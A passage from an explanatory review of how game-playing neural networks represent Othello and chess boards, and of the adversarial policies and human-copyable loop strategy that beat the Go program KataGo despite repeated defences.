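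Maar calls the result "mild evidence" against the theory that individual neurons implement interpretable rules, and adds that the test covered only one set of rules and that the code may have contained a bug. Another reason for caution is that Maar's rules describe a flip exactly, while the neuron for A4 follows a cruder rule and depends on later corrections. If many neurons work like that, a test that keeps only those matching an exact rule could remove the corrections too. The copying mechanism still adds to the explanation, since it operates across the whole board and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their decision trees do not capture it.

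The design of a transformer makes some mixture of this kind likely. Replaying the game can take 60 steps in sequence, but the model has only eight layers. It also cannot start from the finished board of the previous move, because attention at each layer can only bring in what earlier positions had computed by the layer before, and the board is not finished until about the middle of the network. The model therefore has to build each board from unfinished estimates of earlier ones, and quick rules that are usually right help it do this.

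The same network can therefore contain both a readable, editable board and a bundle of rules. The rules are part of how the model computes the board, and later layers use the board to find legal moves. The evidence supports both a world model and a heuristic bundle in Othello-GPT, so the two are not competing explanations. Whether the world model is coherent is a separate question, which depends on how often the rules' errors survive to the final board and whether they survive more often for some histories than for others.

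### Random games and championship games

The compression and detour tests check for this kind of inconsistency. Vafa and colleagues applied them to two of the models from the original Othello study, one trained on random legal games and the other on games from championship tournaments. The two models did about equally well on the next-token test and the board probe.

The model trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction. In the detour test, nearly all its games were valid however many of its moves the testers replaced. Any mistakes its rules make rarely affect its output. The championship model did poorly on both compression and distinction. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, it did not allow the same continuations. In the detour test, it produced mostly invalid games even when the testers replaced only a small fraction of its moves.

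This matches the taxi results, where the model trained on random walks was by far the most robust. The same reservations apply. Tournament players avoid many legal moves, so random replacements resemble the training data only for the model trained on random games. Random games can also be generated in unlimited numbers, unlike tournament records, so the amount of data may have contributed. But these differences don't easily explain the detour failures, since a model that tracked the board would still make only legal moves.

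Even the model trained on random games sometimes makes illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had it generate 1,000 complete games, sampling each move from the model's probabilities, and 885 of the games were legal throughout. With 58 generated moves per game, that is about one illegal move in 500, or 0.2 per cent. The error rate for the model's top choices is only 0.01 per cent, as one would expect, since sampling sometimes picks moves with very low probability.

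Cao and colleagues then looked for signs of rule violations in the activations. They replaced one move in real games with an illegal one, which was on an occupied square, flanked no discs, or would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activations at that move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 per cent accuracy. A second probe, which also identified the rule that the move broke, was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The model had been trained only on legal games, so its training did not require it to mark illegal moves.

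Cao and colleagues also built a detector for illegal moves that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, compared with what is normal at that stage of the game, and treats unusually small shifts as suspicious. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious 68 per cent of the time (chance is 50 per cent). This rose to 75 per cent when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them in terms of a few active features. At the threshold they chose, the version without the autoencoder caught about two-thirds of illegal moves but also flagged about a third of legal ones. The signal is therefore real but too weak to detect illegal moves reliably, and they did not test whether the model itself uses it.

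### Enough of the board to find the next move

The inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a network on a few arbitrarily labelled examples, gives a less favourable picture. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* applied it to the same five kinds of network as in the line experiment, this time trained on 20 million Othello games, with these results:

| Network | Respecting board, trained on moves | Respecting board, untrained | Distinguishing boards, trained on moves | Distinguishing boards, untrained |
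|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Learning to predict moves made four of the five networks more likely to give the same label to histories that lead to the same board, but had no such effect on the transformer. It also made all five more likely to give the same label to histories that lead to different boards.

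A further experiment suggests why. The researchers took networks trained on a million games and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but frequently still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had recovered enough of the board to find the legal next moves and were unreliable about the rest. The legal-move grouping in the taxi model shows the same tendency. Networks that scored worse on the probe were also worse at learning new tasks that depend on the whole board, such as identifying which colour has more discs.

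The board is unreliable here even though linear probes read it almost perfectly. Part of the reason may be that these networks were weaker players, since their top choices were legal only about 90 per cent of the time. The training data also differ. A linear probe learns from many correctly labelled boards, while the fine-tuned network sees only a few arbitrary labels and can fit them using whatever features are most prominent. A network can therefore store the whole board and still rely mostly on the legal moves when it learns something new.

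Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) ask in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* why a model would represent irrelevant parts of the board. They count a disc as useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal next moves. A disc in a filled-up corner, where no line through it contains an empty square, is useless in this sense. Probes can still read useless discs, but less accurately than useful ones.

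They divide the pressure that training puts on a network's representation at any one move into three parts:

- *Direct* pressure comes from predicting the very next move.
- *Pre-caching* comes from later predictions, because attention can look back and use what the network computed earlier.
- *Circuit sharing* arises because the network uses the same weights at every move. If it learns to track a square at moments when that square matters, it will tend to track it at other moments as well.

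To measure each part, Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on 5.12 million random games. They then repeated the training exactly and calculated at each step how much each kind of pressure pushed the network towards its final representation of the board. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, and a positive number means the pressure helped.

| Source of pressure | Useful discs | Useless discs |
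|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-caching | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
| All three | 12.1 to 19.1 | 4.4 to 10.1 |

As expected, predicting the next move did not measurably help the network represent the useless discs. The other two sources did help, circuit sharing the most. When the researchers blocked pre-caching in a separate training run, the network represented the board much less clearly and predicted moves less well.

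These results come from a single training run of a small model and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. But they offer a plausible account of how a next-token predictor can learn a complete board without needing all of it at once. They also suggest that the board will be weakest in details that rarely affect the next move.

### Two sets of rules on one board

Real training data come from many sources with different rules, whereas Othello-GPT learned only one game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained eight-layer transformers on mixtures of two games, with 20 million random games of each. They combined ordinary Othello with three variants:

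- *NoMidFlip* flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked line. If a move flanks B4, C4 and D4, ordinary Othello flips all three, but NoMidFlip leaves C4 alone.
- *DelFlank* removes flanked discs from the board. It also starts from a different layout and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs.
- *Iago* is ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares.

All the models predicted legal moves almost as well as theoretically possible. They also used largely the same board representation for both games. When Chawla and colleagues edited the board using vectors from a probe for the wrong game, the edit worked nearly as well as with the right probe. For Iago, the two sets of board vectors had no obvious similarity, but a single rotation aligned them almost exactly, so the model had learned the same structure twice with different vectors.

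Sharing a board between ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip is difficult because many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The model handles this with a small mechanism around the fourth and fifth layers. One part marks the squares that differ between the two games, and an attention head passes on which game is in progress. To test the mechanism, the researchers took move sequences legal in both games and compared the probability the model gave to next moves legal only in Othello with the probability it gave to those legal only in NoMidFlip. The Othello-only moves received 48 per cent of the combined probability without steering, 68 per cent when the mechanism was steered in one direction, and 1 per cent when it was steered in the other.

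With DelFlank, the model does not keep both boards. Random DelFlank games soon contain a move that ordinary Othello forbids. Of the 20 million in the training set, the researchers estimate that about 19,500 are still legal in ordinary Othello at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. A longer sequence of moves that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, and the model predicts best by treating it that way.

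In doing so, the model tracked the other board less well. On these lists, the probe for the ordinary board was about 99 per cent accurate at the fifth layer, but the one for the DelFlank board was only about 67 per cent accurate, although it worked well on typical DelFlank games. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised this to 77 per cent, so some of the missing board was recoverable, but far from all of it. This loss has almost no effect on predicting games like those in training. But if a DelFlank game happened to look like ordinary Othello for its first 20 moves, the model would enter the rest of the game with a poor record of where the discs are, even though it has learned the rules of DelFlank and can usually track its board.

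## Chess: legal and strong moves in unfamiliar positions

Othello-GPT may make an illegal move because it has tracked the board incorrectly or because it has chosen badly from a correctly tracked board. Some chess models avoid the first problem because they receive the board as input. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained such a model and tested it on positions unlike any in its training data. Its moves were almost always legal, even on absurd boards, but their quality fell sharply as the positions became stranger.

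### Positions missing from the training data

The model is a transformer with about 270 million weights, trained to imitate Stockfish, an engine that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. Each training example pairs a position from an online game with the move that Stockfish rated highest after spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move. The input is a line of text giving the squares of the pieces, the side to move and a few details such as castling rights. The output is a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves. The model does not search, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

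Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. In these, a player had more pieces of one kind than normal, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and turns into another piece. The training data still included plenty of queens and bishops, but never in these combinations.

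The study distinguishes *rule extrapolation*, which means continuing to make legal moves on unfamiliar boards, from *strategy adaptation*, which means finding good moves when learned habits no longer fit. The table gives the percentage of the model's moves that were legal, that matched Stockfish's first choice, and that were among Stockfish's top ten.

| Positions | Legal | First choice | Top ten |
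|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Familiar game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0 | 22.8 | 84.6 |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

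Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, in the same order for both sides. The king must start between the rooks, and the bishops must start on opposite colours. The other shuffled positions do not have to meet these two conditions. The crowded boards have two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

### Legal moves and good moves

The model made only four illegal moves in 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles. In all four, it moved a pinned piece, which exposed its own king to attack. How a queen moves depends only on its square and the pieces in its way, so a network that has learned this for one queen needs no new rule for a third. A pin, however, involves at least three pieces. Good legal-move scores on strange boards could therefore come from either a large set of local rules, like those in Othello-GPT, or a single general algorithm.

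A puzzle has one clearly best move, but most positions have several good ones. A deeper Stockfish search agreed with the dataset's own Stockfish labels on only 63 of 100 familiar game positions, so the model's 56 per cent on such positions is better than it looks. The top-ten scores for starting positions are less impressive than they seem, because a starting position has at most 20 legal moves and a random legal move would be in the top ten at least half the time.

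The model's moves in the Chess960 starting positions show more clearly that it relied on habit. It advanced the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 72 per cent of them, regardless of which pieces stood behind the pawns. Stockfish chose one of these two moves in only 28 per cent.

On the crowded boards, the model seems to have lost its ability to choose strong moves but mostly kept its grasp of the rules. By a rough count, each board has about 65 legal moves, so a random legal move would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.5 per cent of the time and one of its top ten about 15 per cent. The model's moves did so 2 and 14 per cent of the time. White is so far ahead on these boards that many moves probably win, so a mismatch need not be a blunder, but there is no sign that anything the model had learned about good moves carried over. Still, 90 per cent of its moves were legal, although only about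 3 per cent of its 1,968 possible outputs would be.

Giving a model the board does not guarantee this result. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave general language models the board in the same text format. The models, all since superseded, ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The positions were common openings, positions reached by 20 random moves, and pieces scattered at random. Illegal moves became much more frequent as the positions became less familiar, although the rules stayed the same. Without extended reasoning, move quality on the scattered boards fell to the level of random legal play. This measure does not separate choosing legal moves from choosing strong ones, because it scores an illegal move as the worst possible blunder. Reasoning improved the results, but each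 token of it helped less on unfamiliar boards.

### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Small error rates matter more over a whole game. Mészáros and colleagues entered their model in tournaments against the five weakest settings of Stockfish and let it play on Lichess, a public chess site. It played standard chess, Chess960 and Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins Horde by checkmate as usual, but Black has to capture every white piece. Stockfish cannot play Horde, so the model's engine opponents in that variant were settings of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants.

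| Variant | Legal moves | Tournament place (of 6) | Tournament points won | Lichess players it outranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 3rd | 61% | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 36% | 42.9% |
| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 15% | 8.4% |

If a game lasted 40 moves per side and errors were independent, the model would play about 97 per cent of standard games without an illegal move, 77 per cent of Chess960 games and 19 per cent of Horde games. So even the model's stronger ability, making legal moves, is unreliable over a full game of Horde.

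In the tournament, the model's share of the points fell from 61 per cent in standard chess to 36 per cent in Chess960. The Lichess results suggest that it plays Chess960 almost as well as standard chess, which Mészáros and colleagues think is because human players also rely on memorised openings and so lose strength in Chess960. The tournament is the better comparison because the model faced the same opponents in both variants. On Lichess, 14 per cent of its standard games at the main time setting were against humans, compared with 57 per cent of its Chess960 games.

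In Horde, the model won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Black has a new goal in this variant, and Mészáros and colleagues count the wins with Black as a sign of adaptation. However, nothing in the model's input indicates that the goal has changed. Capturing undefended pieces, a good habit in ordinary chess, also happens to serve Black's new goal in Horde.

The model also lacks one fact about the state of the game, because its input is only the current position and doesn't show whether that position has occurred before. This matters because a game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. On Lichess, 41 per cent of the model's standard games at the main time setting were draws.

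### Own pieces first

Early in training, the model spread its probability almost evenly over all moves. In the one puzzle illustrated, it first shifted probability to the pieces of the player whose turn it was, well before it settled on the right piece. Across 1,000 puzzles with familiar boards and 1,000 with unfamiliar ones, its top choice became legal on the familiar boards first. It began giving most of its probability to legal moves as a group only after its top choice was legal on both. Most of this improvement came in the first million of ten million training steps.

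Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for the source of weak Chess960 play inside the earlier model whose design Mészáros and colleagues copied. They trained probes to recognise strategic ideas such as a knight outpost, an advanced square where a knight is hard to dislodge. One probe's accuracy for outposts fell from 84 per cent on standard positions to 72 per cent on Chess960. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns, but the evidence is weak because they had only 40 Chess960 positions per idea and the probe itself may have failed to transfer.

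### Looking ahead without a search

Good judgement in chess often depends on what will happen a few moves later. Stockfish works this out by search, but a network that answers in a single pass would have to do it internally. In 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs that one network does. They studied a network of 109 million weights from Leela Chess Zero, an engine in which a neural network guides a search, and tested it without the search. According to *Chessformer* (2026), versions of Leela with a newer network have since outperformed tournament fields that included Stockfish.

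This network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test where it stores information about a future move. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. Counting each side's turn as a move, h4 is the destination of the third move. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move.

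The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They then tested each puzzle as follows:

1. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly alters the network's preferred move but hardly affects the weaker network.
2. Run the network on both boards.
3. Copy the activations for one square at one layer from the changed board into the run on the original board.
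4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

The changed square mattered most in the early layers, and the destination of the first move mattered most in the late layers. In the middle layers, the destination of the third move became unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The equivalent drop for the most influential of the remaining squares was from 50 to 37 per cent.

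They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one connection to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information from its destination, so that the network could not work out what the rook would do there. In 60 per cent of the longer puzzles, blocking the matching heads in this way had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. A simple probe identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained network.

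This goes beyond what researchers have found in Othello-GPT, whose activations contain the current board but show no sign of future moves. The puzzles were unusually hard, though, and most involved a capture on the square of the first move, so they are weak evidence of how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The network might also have memorised patterns that span several moves, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a line for a rook. Such a pattern would make h4 important too, but it might not carry over to a new arrangement of pieces as a general procedure would.

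### What the follow-up studies found

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe could still read the seventh move, but only weakly. In positions with two about equally good first moves, disrupting the later moves of one line often made the network favour the other, so it seems to evaluate more than one line. But the mechanism varied with the type of position. The head Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, especially if checkmate followed, and another head was more active in longer lines without checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and such specialisation is consistent with a mixture of the two.

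The network may calculate the right move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that the same Leela network would choose after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but another move had overtaken it by the end. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The forgotten puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker ones. The probe read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

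The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. Its late layers generally shift towards safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously missed but failed 129 it had previously solved.

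Leela's network learns to match the results of a search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 per cent of the weight on average, so the training objective does not explain the forgetting. Positions like these probably never came up in training. The network seems to apply a preference for safety that works in ordinary games to rare positions where it is wrong. The exact mechanism is unknown, and the experiments that changed the activations used only one network.

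Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar case in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 29 per cent and another move 36 per cent. Removing a white pawn that played no part in the checkmate raised the checkmating move's probability to 92 per cent. Suppressing the single internal feature that detected the pawn had almost the same effect. They attribute the mistake to the network overestimating the need to defend. This is only one position, but it shows how an irrelevant detail can make the network miss a checkmate in one move.

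### Chess from a list of moves

All the models so far receive the board as input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't count a board that anyone can read from the input as a learned world model, so these networks could only have learned how the pieces move and which moves are good. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers, one character at a time, on 16 million human games written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". These models had to work out the position themselves.

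The larger model, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. Memorised games do not explain this, because by the tenth turn all 100 games in a sample had reached move sequences that were not in the training data. A linear probe identified the contents of a square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent in an untrained network. To test whether the model used this representation of the board, Karvonen edited its activations to erase a piece it was about to move. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 41 to 92 per cent.

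Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, tested models like this against adversarial opponents. They trained 24 models on lists of moves, and those trained on the most data chose legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary games. Their strongest opponent always plays the legal move that makes the model most likely to reply illegally. Against a model trained to predict moves in Karvonen's 16 million games, this opponent forced an illegal move in about 39 per cent of games that began with openings from the training data. After 20, 40 and 60 random opening moves, the figures were 67, 79 and 86 per cent. Here, unfamiliar positions weaken the model's ability to follow the rules as well as its ability to choose strong moves.

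Random training games did not help, unlike in the taxi and Othello studies. The same opponent forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against a model trained on 10 million random games. This is probably because the model spreads its probability over all the legal moves, so a small error can make an illegal move the most probable. A model trained on human games concentrates its probability on a few good moves, so it would take a larger error to make an illegal move the most probable.

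Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board their probes read has little influence on the chosen move, which seems to contradict Karvonen. The results may differ because their probes read the last layer, by which point the network may have finished using the board. In Karvonen's smaller model, editing the board representation at the fifth of eight layers made 85.5 per cent of moves legal on the changed board. Editing it at the last layer made only 42.5 per cent legal, barely above the 41 per cent without any edit.

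Karvonen's models also show that weak play in unfamiliar positions need not mean a loss of ability. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish, the larger model scored 69.6 per cent from the normal starting position but only 16.7 per cent after 20 random moves. It was trained to predict human moves, and a game that opens with random moves looks like one between poor players. A probe for player strength classified 99.4 per cent of such games as low-skilled. When Karvonen added a vector for high skill to the model's activations, its score after random openings rose to 43.2 per cent. Much of the drop therefore came from the model predicting weak play when it could have played better.

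## Go: superhuman programs beaten by a simple strategy

Unlike Karvonen's chess models, which imitate human players, the leading Go programs learn to win by playing against themselves, and they search ahead before each move. They are not sequence predictors, but they have an explicit goal, so their losses directly measure how much a faulty concept harms their play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, running at a superhuman setting. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges one rare arrangement of stones. Several attempts to remove the fault have failed.

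### Groups, liberties and loops

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group can decide the game.

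Most groups have the shape of a line or a tree. A cyclic group forms a closed loop, usually with some enemy stones inside. Suppose a black loop encloses a few white stones and is itself surrounded by White. The loop is normally safe if Black captures the inner stones before White fills the loop's liberties, but Black loses all of it if White fills them first. The inner stones usually have few liberties, so even an amateur can see that Black should capture them.

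KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network receives the board and some precomputed facts, such as liberty counts, and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search explores possible continuations using the exact rules of Go and the network's estimates. The number of visits measures how much the search explores. With one visit, KataGo plays from the network's output, at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman above about 128 visits.

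### Training an opponent

The adversary began with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires running the network but not seeing its weights. The researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. They then raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits.

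The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass in a row. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. A hand-written defence against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with this defence, and the new adversary learned to capture cyclic groups. It also beat KataGo without the defence, as the table shows. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

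| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. A novice among the researchers beat the adversary, and after more than 2,300 public games on a Go server it ranked at about the level of a beginner. It prepares its capture over a hundred moves or more, a more elaborate strategy than that of the strongest chess opponent built by Balogh and Jelasity, which looks only one reply ahead.

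### A trap that people can copy

In one typical game, KataGo played Black and estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one corner that looked lost. KataGo's stones enclosed it, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded those stones, leading KataGo to connect them into a loop. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the whole loop. In such games, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

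Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public server, a version of KataGo, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. The weakness the adversary found therefore does not depend on an exact sequence of moves.

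Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still predicting moves as if it were playing KataGo. People have since used the strategy against both programs and several others. Wang has suggested that programs with similar designs and training may learn similar heuristics, and so have the same flaws.

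### One stone that closes the loop

Wang and colleagues studied how the network processes loops by comparing pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The loop was complete in one position and broken in the other. This difference hardly affected the score, the best moves or which groups were safe, but it changed KataGo's evaluation dramatically. A few channels (sets of activations that cover the whole board) in the 26th of the network's roughly 40 layers differed strongly between the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. Moving a stone when the loop was already broken had no such effect on these channels.

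A version of KataGo trained on cyclic positions differed from the older version in the same channels. The channels are therefore closely connected with the fault, but the researchers caution that the fault may originate earlier in the network. They did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, so the evidence is more like a successful probe than a successful intervention.

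David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the error may arise because the network judges a group by passing information from stone to stone and cannot tell when the information has returned to its starting point. This would correctly count three liberties on a line of stones, but on a loop it would count the same three again on a second lap, making the group look far safer than it is. The network already receives liberty counts as input, so the error would have to be in a later estimate of the group's safety. Nobody has yet traced such a calculation through the network.

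### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023 the original adversary won 6 per cent of games against KataGo without search and none when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing cyclic groups.

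Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In the first, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and an adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which they trained from scratch through self-play. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, which might encourage rules that work only locally, whereas a vision transformer can relate any two parts of the board directly. The transformer reached roughly the level of a top professional.

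For each defence, the table shows how often a newly trained adversary won at two levels of search by the defended program. The last column compares the adversary's total training computation with the program's.

| Defence | Won at 4,096 visits | Won at 65,536 visits | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
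| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks high because the transformer had little training and because the total for its adversary includes the training of the original adversary, from which it started. The extra training for the new attack took less computation than training the transformer.

The defences worked against attacks the programs had already faced. The adversary that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version won only 3 per cent against the May 2024 version, which had trained on positions from the adversary's games. The nine-round program lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier adversaries when it searched enough. But a new adversary that used a larger, oblong loop won 75 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version. A person would see all these loops as the same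 problem with the same solution, but the networks seem to have learned to handle particular sizes, locations and inner shapes.

A different kind of attack led the December 2023 version to give away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented the recapture. The network's input marks moves that this rule forbids, but the adversary still won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. Its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

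Most of the new adversaries started from one that already attacked loops, which partly explains why they kept attacking them. But one that started from an earlier, non-cyclic version also ended up attacking loops when trained against the nine-round program. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online article about this research, KataGo's developer also classed that attack as cyclic. Loops also help an attacker because the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, where a search is unlikely to find it, whereas the two-stone trick always plays out within a few moves.

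The transformer's failure shows that convolution is not the only cause. On an 11 × 11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a position that Black should win, but the transformer gave White an 80 per cent chance of winning at 512 visits. When they changed one stone to break the loop, the figure fell to 1.7 per cent. They think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely encounter an attack on a loop, so training does not correct its misjudgement. However, they did not test another training method, and the fault could also be a more general one in deep learning.

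Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, placed transformer layers between convolutional ones. On 24 recorded games involving the original adversary, this reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. They did not train a new adversary against their network, and every defence tested that way has so far failed. Tseng and colleagues still think that training on enough varied attacks might succeed. Their own nine rounds of training covered few kinds of attack, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

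### Average and worst-case strength

KataGo receives the true board and its search applies the exact rules, so it does not lose track of the board the way the taxi model loses track of its position. Its failures show that it lacks a reliable concept of when a looped group is safe, not that it lacks a coherent model of how stones and captures work. This is consistent with KataGo judging safety by a heuristic that works on ordinary groups, but it does not show that the rest of its skill is a heuristic bundle.

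The fault also has little effect on ordinary play. With only 64 visits, the December 2023 version of KataGo had an estimated rating of 3,951, above the highest that any human had reached. Professionals had used KataGo for years without anyone, as far as Wang and colleagues know, exploiting the fault. Cyclic groups are rare in normal games, so even a large error about them hardly changes KataGo's average-case strength, which is how well it does against the opponents it usually meets. The error matters much more for worst-case strength, which is how well it does against the opponent that harms it most, because KataGo loses nearly every game to an opponent that creates cyclic groups on purpose.

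Improving a program's ordinary play need not improve its resistance to adversaries, or vice versa. As the vision transformer trained, it became stronger in ordinary play but more vulnerable to the original adversary. An early, much weaker version of KataGo sometimes survived an attack that beat the strongest version, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves that happened to save the threatened group. The nine rounds of attack and defence reduced ordinary strength only slightly. At 4,096 visits, the resulting program was still clearly superhuman, though it was rated about 107 points below the original KataGo and lost to it in 66 per cent of games.

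### How far search makes up for the fault

In principle, enough search would correct any misjudgement, because it would eventually reach the capture. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. With the 1,600 visits it had used in the games, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in two positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

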